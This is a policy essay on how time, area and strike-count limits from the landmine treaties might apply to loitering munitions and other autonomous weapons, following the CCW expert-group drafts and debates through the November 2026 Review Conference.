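The amended protocol entered into force only on 3 December 1998, a year after the signing in Ottawa, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. This timing complicates the lesson about limits, because states signed in Ottawa before the new limits had taken effect. They had seen what mines did without effective limits and expected the new rules to change too little.

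Limits on anti-personnel mines depend on armies fencing minefields, keeping records and returning to clear the mines, which many armies and armed groups had not done. A farmer who finds a self-deactivating mine can't tell whether its battery is dead. A ban is also easier to check, because any new anti-personnel mine is a violation, whereas checking a 10% limit on self-destruct failures requires counting the mines that fail. An active mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, even if it has a timer.

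The ICRC credits the mine ban with a vast decrease in victims, but considers the most successful treaties to be those adopted before a weapon reached the battlefield, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons that search for targets are already in service, so in this respect they resemble mines more than blinding lasers. Military powers were reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries did, and they are likely to be reluctant to give up loitering munitions for the same reason.

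### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine ban treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine claims to have put its obligations under the mine ban on hold until the fighting with Russia ends, but legal experts, the UN and Canada object that the treaty does not permit such a step. The five governments that left fear an attack by Russia, which never joined either treaty.

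Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain that increase, because the first of them didn't take effect until the last days of December. Most members have stayed, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports 124 countries in the cluster munition treaty.

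All five countries that left the mine ban still belong to Amended Protocol II. If they lay anti-personnel mines, they must either fence the mined area or use mines that meet the 30-day and 120-day standards. The United States, Russia, China and India have also accepted the protocol but not the ban. Military powers that reject a prohibition may therefore accept limits, and those limits can still bind countries that leave a prohibition.

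That is a modest argument for limits on autonomous weapons. States accepted the 30-day limit partly because they give up little by following it. They would give up far more under a ten-minute limit on a weapon that can search for nine hours, and governments that left the mine ban under threat might leave such a treaty too. Membership is also weak evidence of compliance. Russia has belonged to the protocol throughout its invasion of Ukraine, where mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of the country.

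### How a loitering munition differs from a mine

With both weapons, a person makes the legal judgement in advance and the target triggers the strike. This similarity supports the older treaties' general method of combining timers, boundaries and limits on numbers.

The time limits in the mine rules cannot be applied to loitering munitions. The mine rules limit how long the danger outlasts the fighting, while a time limit on a loitering munition must be short enough for the commander's judgement to stay valid throughout. A mine that works for 30 days is active 80 times as long as a Harpy that flies for nine hours. Suppose something at a quiet site invalidates the original judgement once every ten days on average. If such changes happen at random, the chance of at least one is 95% in 30 days and about 4% in nine hours, so a commander's judgement cannot be assumed to hold for 30 days.

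An area limit is harder to enforce on a weapon that moves. A mine threatens vehicles that come within a few metres of it, while a drone searches for them. Enclosing a permitted area of 10 by 10 kilometres would take 40 kilometres of fence, usually on ground the enemy holds, so the boundary has to be programmed into the weapon and depends on its navigation. A mine with a failed timer normally stays at its recorded position, if there is a record, but a Harpy whose timer and geofence both failed could fly another 185 kilometres in an hour.

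The drone is safer in other ways. Its fuel runs out within hours, and it leaves at most one unexploded warhead, whereas a single Gator bomb scattered dozens of mines.

This advantage disappears if the drone can land. A drone that sits beside a road with its motors off, waiting for a vehicle to pass, might last for days on its battery. While it waits, it arguably fits the protocol's definition of a mine, which covers a munition placed on the ground that explodes because of a vehicle's presence or proximity. A lawyer could answer that the drone has to take off and attack first. A time limit would have to include time on the ground, because a limit on flight hours alone would not restrict how long the drone could wait.

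## How states have written the limits into policy and draft rules

Older treaties mostly cover weapons that stay in place, so states have needed new wording for weapons that move and search. The American military began writing it before the CCW talks started. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe.

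The clause's only standard is what the commander intends. A drone sent to search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours meets it by staying inside the area and stopping on time. The clause excludes a drone with an unreliable timer, which might search for six hours when the commander wanted 20 minutes. It does not mention the number of strikes.

The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Congressional Research Service (2026) treated this as current policy in March 2026. It cites a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. As Sari notes, the directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. But it exempts mines, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other country.

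### From the 2023 draft articles to the text of December 2025

In March 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles, based on existing international humanitarian law, to the CCW expert group. Under the draft, states would develop autonomous weapons only if users could anticipate and control the effects of an attack as far as the principles of distinction and proportionality require. Limits on targets, duration, area and scale were ways to meet that standard.

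The expert group's report that year used similar language. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it as recommending that states limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

A longer version followed in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising this draft since 2024 based on states' proposals. Under the draft, states should ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting "the scale of the operation". Scale here covers target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. Under a separate paragraph, states should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects".

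The ICRC uses "scale" to mean the number of engagements, while the December text uses it to cover all the limits. A delegate can easily argue for deleting the explicit mention of the number of engagements on the grounds that "scale" already covers it. But a commander who reads only "scale" may not realise that the rule limits the number of strikes.

The separate paragraph also added the requirement of a defined perimeter, which means someone must draw a boundary around the permitted area, whereas a state could describe a weapon's geographical scope as anywhere within 50 kilometres of the launcher. The term "military objects" is less clear. The ICRC reads it as military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A government could also read it as any military objective, including a bus the military has borrowed, in which case the term would add nothing to existing law.

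The text uses "should" for all these measures, so they are only recommendations. However, it prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. A state that ignored the recommended limits would therefore break a rule only if users also could not anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

By July 2026 the chair had turned the text into a draft report without the separate paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the draft's operational restrictions as scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. On 1 September, during the group's last session, the chair proposed deleting the number of engagements too.

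| Text | Target types, duration and area | Number of engagements | Separate perimeter and "military objects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's report, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chair's proposal, 1 September 2026 | Yes | No | No |

### The debate of 1 September 2026

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate, shows that governments disagreed about deleting the reference to the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference restored. Norway accepted that "scale" covered it but argued that commanders need concrete guidance. It said that requiring new authorisation after a set number of engagements is a practical way to keep a weapon in line with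 what its commander intended.

China wanted to delete the draft's limits on scale, duration and geographical scope and keep only the limit on types of targets. It argued that the test should be whether an attack meets the principles of IHL, which armed forces can do in different ways on different battlefields. The argument would be stronger if the draft still limited targets to objects that are military in themselves. Without that restriction, a commander under China's version would have to limit the types of targets but would have no guidance on which types to choose.

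The United States offered to keep duration and area, but as examples of measures that reduce the civilian harm expected from an attack. Its wording was stricter than the chair's draft in one respect. The draft required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the American delegate objected that IHL requires them to do so where necessary. The delegate said of deactivating weapons "in a timely manner" that "IHL does not abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". The United States preferred the wording of the CCW's mine rules, under which a weapon becomes harmless, to the extent feasible, when it no longer serves its military purpose.

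The American delegate also responded to a concern, raised by Ireland and others, that a long time might pass between a person's judgement and the strike. The United States proposed measures, again to the extent feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. This approach relies on supervision instead of a time limit. If the enemy jams the link, supervision is no longer feasible, and the weapon could still strike on the basis of the original judgement for as long as it can fly.

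Delegations disagreed most about whether the list was mandatory. Israel called the measures practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Belgium wanted the measures to be mandatory, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. Pakistan said that if the group could not make the list mandatory, it should not make it optional either. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence for not making the list either mandatory or optional.

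The ICRC considered all the listed measures necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It pointed out that this required little of states, because the text set no maximum area or duration.

### What the group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, he said the list of measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. Switzerland called the text a possible basis for agreement but warned against weakening it further. The next day Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. That evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. The report is dated 4 September, although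 AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday the 5th.

When the chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he described a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, along with measures for exercising that control and judgment. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December text had used the phrase "human judgement and control". Several governments had resisted the new word order because it separates "human" from "control", and Pakistan feared that readers might think a machine could control itself.

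Paragraph 36 contains the measures, and it most likely keeps the limits on target types, duration, area and scale in the general form of the 2023 report. It probably omits the limit on the number of engagements, since the chair had proposed deleting it and the 2023 report doesn't include it. The ICRC's restriction on targets had already been dropped before the session.

The report is not binding, because it contains elements for a possible instrument and leaves open whether that instrument will be a treaty. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey's list of paragraphs that use "must" does not include paragraph 36, but Turkey said the list was incomplete.

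Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Paragraph 25 of the report also largely defines which weapons these measures cover. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The chair recorded that a system qualifies by its capability, whatever its main purpose. A Mini Harpy with the autonomous option would therefore qualify even when an operator picks each target, so no one would need to prove which mode it was in.

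The limits may have a loophole for groups of targets. The chair distinguished a category of targets, within which the weapon chooses, from a specific group that people have picked, such as a particular formation. The limits cover a weapon sent against a category, but apparently not one sent against a specific group. If so, a commander could name an enemy tank battalion spread over many square kilometres, and the limits might not apply to the drone that searches for its vehicles.

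Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may strike, and that these roles can change during an operation. What counts as the "weapon" then changes too, which would make a cap on strikes per weapon very hard to apply.

### Why the lost restriction on targets matters for time and area

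In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC supported the draft report as a basis for negotiations but objected that the text did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It proposed a new paragraph, 36(b) bis, to restore that restriction, and repeated its concern about civilian vehicles that soldiers use only briefly.

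Without a restriction to narrow target profiles, the limits on time and area have to prevent the mistakes that such a restriction would rule out. Suppose civilians arrive near a target once every eight hours on average, and the commander accepts a 5% chance that civilians arrive or the target's status changes while the drone is active. If the drone looks only for tanks, whose status hardly ever changes, it can be active for about 25 minutes. If it looks for borrowed buses, whose status also changes every eight hours on average, the limit falls to about 12 minutes.

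The effect on area can be much larger. In the earlier example of open country, with five civilian lorries in 100 square kilometres, the expected number of wrong triggers was only 0.05 because the drone mistook just 1% of them for military ones. Now suppose the enemy has borrowed a common civilian model, and the user loads a profile of that model. If all five civilian lorries are of the same model, each of them matches the profile correctly. To keep the expected number at 0.05, the user would have to shrink the permitted area to

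0.05 / (0.05 × 1) = 1 square kilometre

A better sensor would not help, because a borrowed lorry looks like any other. Removing the restriction changes nothing for commanders who target only tanks and radars. But the text no longer requires other commanders to keep to such targets, and it doesn't require them to compensate by shortening the search or reducing the area.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

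The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says they wanted to negotiate it within a year. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, 66 of them CCW parties. During the conference it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

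The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already governs these weapons. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

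On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A binding CCW rule on duration, area or scale is therefore unlikely before 2029. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

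### Fixed numbers

Drafters will have to decide how specific to make the limits in the next text. They could include figures, such as ten minutes, one square kilometre and one strike.

A fixed time limit protects against wishful thinking. A commander who badly wants to destroy a target has a motive to believe that the area will stay quiet, and staff can seldom prove otherwise. Manufacturers can build the limit into a weapon before they sell it, soldiers can learn it quickly, and an investigator only has to check how long the weapon operated. States have also agreed on somewhat arbitrary limits before, such as 30 days for scattered mines, and such a rule can be useful even if 29 or 31 days would have worked as well.

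However, limiting how long a weapon can search can greatly reduce its military effectiveness. Suppose a remote radar transmits at random moments, once every two hours on average, and a Harpy loitering munition strikes as soon as it detects a transmission. A search of t hours has a 1 − exp(−t/2) chance of detecting one.

| | 10-minute search | 8-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the radar | 8% | 98% |
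| Chance that the launch judgement goes out of date | 0.07% | 3.3% |

The second row assumes that something relevant changes at the site once every ten days on average. The ten-minute limit reduces the attacker's effectiveness by 90 percentage points and the other risk by about three. An air force could cover the same eight hours by launching 48 Harpies one after another, with a new judgement each time, but few could afford to.

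The same ten minutes would be far too long in a busy street, where the chance of a change in that time was 39% in the earlier example. Commanders might still take the legal maximum to mean that ten minutes is safe there. A limit strict enough for the street, about one minute, would make almost every search impossible. A government that expects to fight an enemy with good air defences has a serious reason to reject any single figure.

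### Limits by type of weapon

Separate rules for different weapons would avoid much of this loss. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could stay active for hours without a strike cap. A drone that looks for radars could be allowed to operate for hours in a surveyed area, while one that looks for vehicles could be limited to minutes and a single strike before someone checks the result. Separate rules would also make it easier to meet Singapore's objection in September that nobody can intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement that lasts seconds.

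Existing arms treaties already set different rules for weapons with different targets, such as anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. A mine's type is fixed, but if a drone has a camera, its owner can switch it from attacking radars to attacking vehicles by loading another target profile. Drafters would therefore have to classify weapons by what they are looking for on a particular mission. Governments would then argue over what each profile covers, such as whether "air-defence equipment" means only a radar or also the ordinary lorries that bring its fuel.

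Location matters as much as type. Even a detailed table of weapons would set the same number of hours for a radar beside an apartment building as for one on an empty hillside, so it would need an additional rule for populated areas.

### A duty left to the commander

Under a general duty, the treaty would state the purpose of the limits, and commanders would choose the figures. In the earlier examples, the longest acceptable active period at a 5% chance of a change ranged from one minute in a street to twelve hours at a remote radar site. Diplomats drafting a treaty cannot know which situation a commander will face. IHL already relies on commanders to make the harder judgement of whether expected civilian harm is excessive.

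Supporters of strict regulation have made this case too. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit harm from weapons, proposed prohibiting some systems and creating a duty to control the time, duration and location of use for the others, so that people can apply the wider rules effectively. It doubted that drafters could reduce the problem to one set of technological objects. A general duty can also remain applicable as technology changes. It is the only one of these approaches to have won consensus in the expert group, though in a non-binding text.

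A rule that relies on a commander's judgement is weak because a careless commander can always claim to have exercised it. A court could still convict someone who let a drone search a crowded town for six hours. It could ask whether any reasonable military commander would have done this, a standard that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed and that Ukraine reminded the expert group of. The court would need evidence of what the accused knew at the time, which armed forces usually hold.

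A treaty could reduce this problem without prescribing figures by requiring the commander to set a finishing time, a boundary and a strike cap before every activation, and to record the reasons. Launching a weapon without these limits would then be a violation even if nobody was hurt. This is close to the ICRC's reading of the September list, in which every measure is necessary but the details vary. Drafters could also add default figures that a senior officer may exceed by giving written reasons. The Harpy could then still search for eight hours over an empty valley, but the same request for a town would be hard to justify in writing.

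Such a rule seems better than a single maximum for all weapons and much better than a list of suggestions. But it would not satisfy the governments that rejected compulsory measures in September, and an army in a hurry may fill in the reasons without thinking about them.

### Checking a setting from outside

All of these approaches are hard to verify. An inspector can measure a drone's fuel tank or count its warheads, but the active period is a number stored in the drone's memory, and a soldier can change it from ten minutes to six hours after the inspector has left. Endurance is a poor substitute measure, because a drone may need hours of fuel just to reach the place where it will search for ten minutes.

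Fixed numerical limits are easier for outsiders to check than a general duty to limit searches, because observers can sometimes see a violation. Suppose radar operators track a drone that circles for two hours with no detected radio contact and then dives on a lorry that arrived five minutes earlier. Nobody could have picked that lorry before launch, so the drone almost certainly found it by itself. If a treaty limits such searches to ten minutes, this is good evidence of a violation. Under a general duty, it shows only that the commander chose a long search. The inference fails if the drone received orders over a link that the observers missed.

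Captured weapons can reveal more, as the target list in the Russian drone's code did in Zaporizhzhia. But an army that expects the enemy to capture its drones has good military reasons to encrypt such code.

Mission logs are the usual proposal for checking that a weapon stayed within its limits. A useful log would record the target profile, the time and place of activation, the boundary, the maximum number of strikes, and every strike or change of settings. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so the launcher or ground station has to keep a copy of the settings. That copy shows what limits the commander set, but not whether the drone stayed within them.

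Armed forces will not publish such logs during a war, because they reveal tactics. They could instead give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log soon after the mission, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't disclose the log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone edits the log. An investigator could therefore check that a log produced two years later has not been changed since the deposit. The method cannot detect false entries made before the deposit or missions that nobody logged. It would help a state's own courts and allies more than it would help an enemy.

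Legal reviews take place earlier, before an army buys or uses a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. The December 2025 text recommended such reviews for autonomous weapons, and repeating them after modifications that significantly affect targeting or expected effects. Lengthening a drone's search from ten minutes to six hours should count as such a modification. Reviewers could also give commanders limits to follow by approving a weapon only up to the longest search, the largest area and the largest group that its tests support.

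Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the December text made even the exchange of review practices voluntary. Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said in September that it would review weapons according to its own obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. An outside expert without the code could still test a drone on a range, using the settings its owner chose for that day.
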